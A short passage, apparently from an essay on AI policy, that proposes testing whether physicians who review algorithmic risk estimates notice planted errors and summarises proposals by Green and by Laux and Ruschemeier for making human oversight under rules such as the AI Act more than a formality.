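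A hospital could test whether its overseers notice errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. It could plant 20 wrong risk estimates among real ones over several months and count how many the physician questions, as long as someone withdraws each one before it affects treatment. If she questions only two, the hospital should not count her review as a safeguard.

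Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have a say in approving it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose more narrowly that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Under either proposal, a hospital could no longer satisfy the rules just by naming the person in charge.
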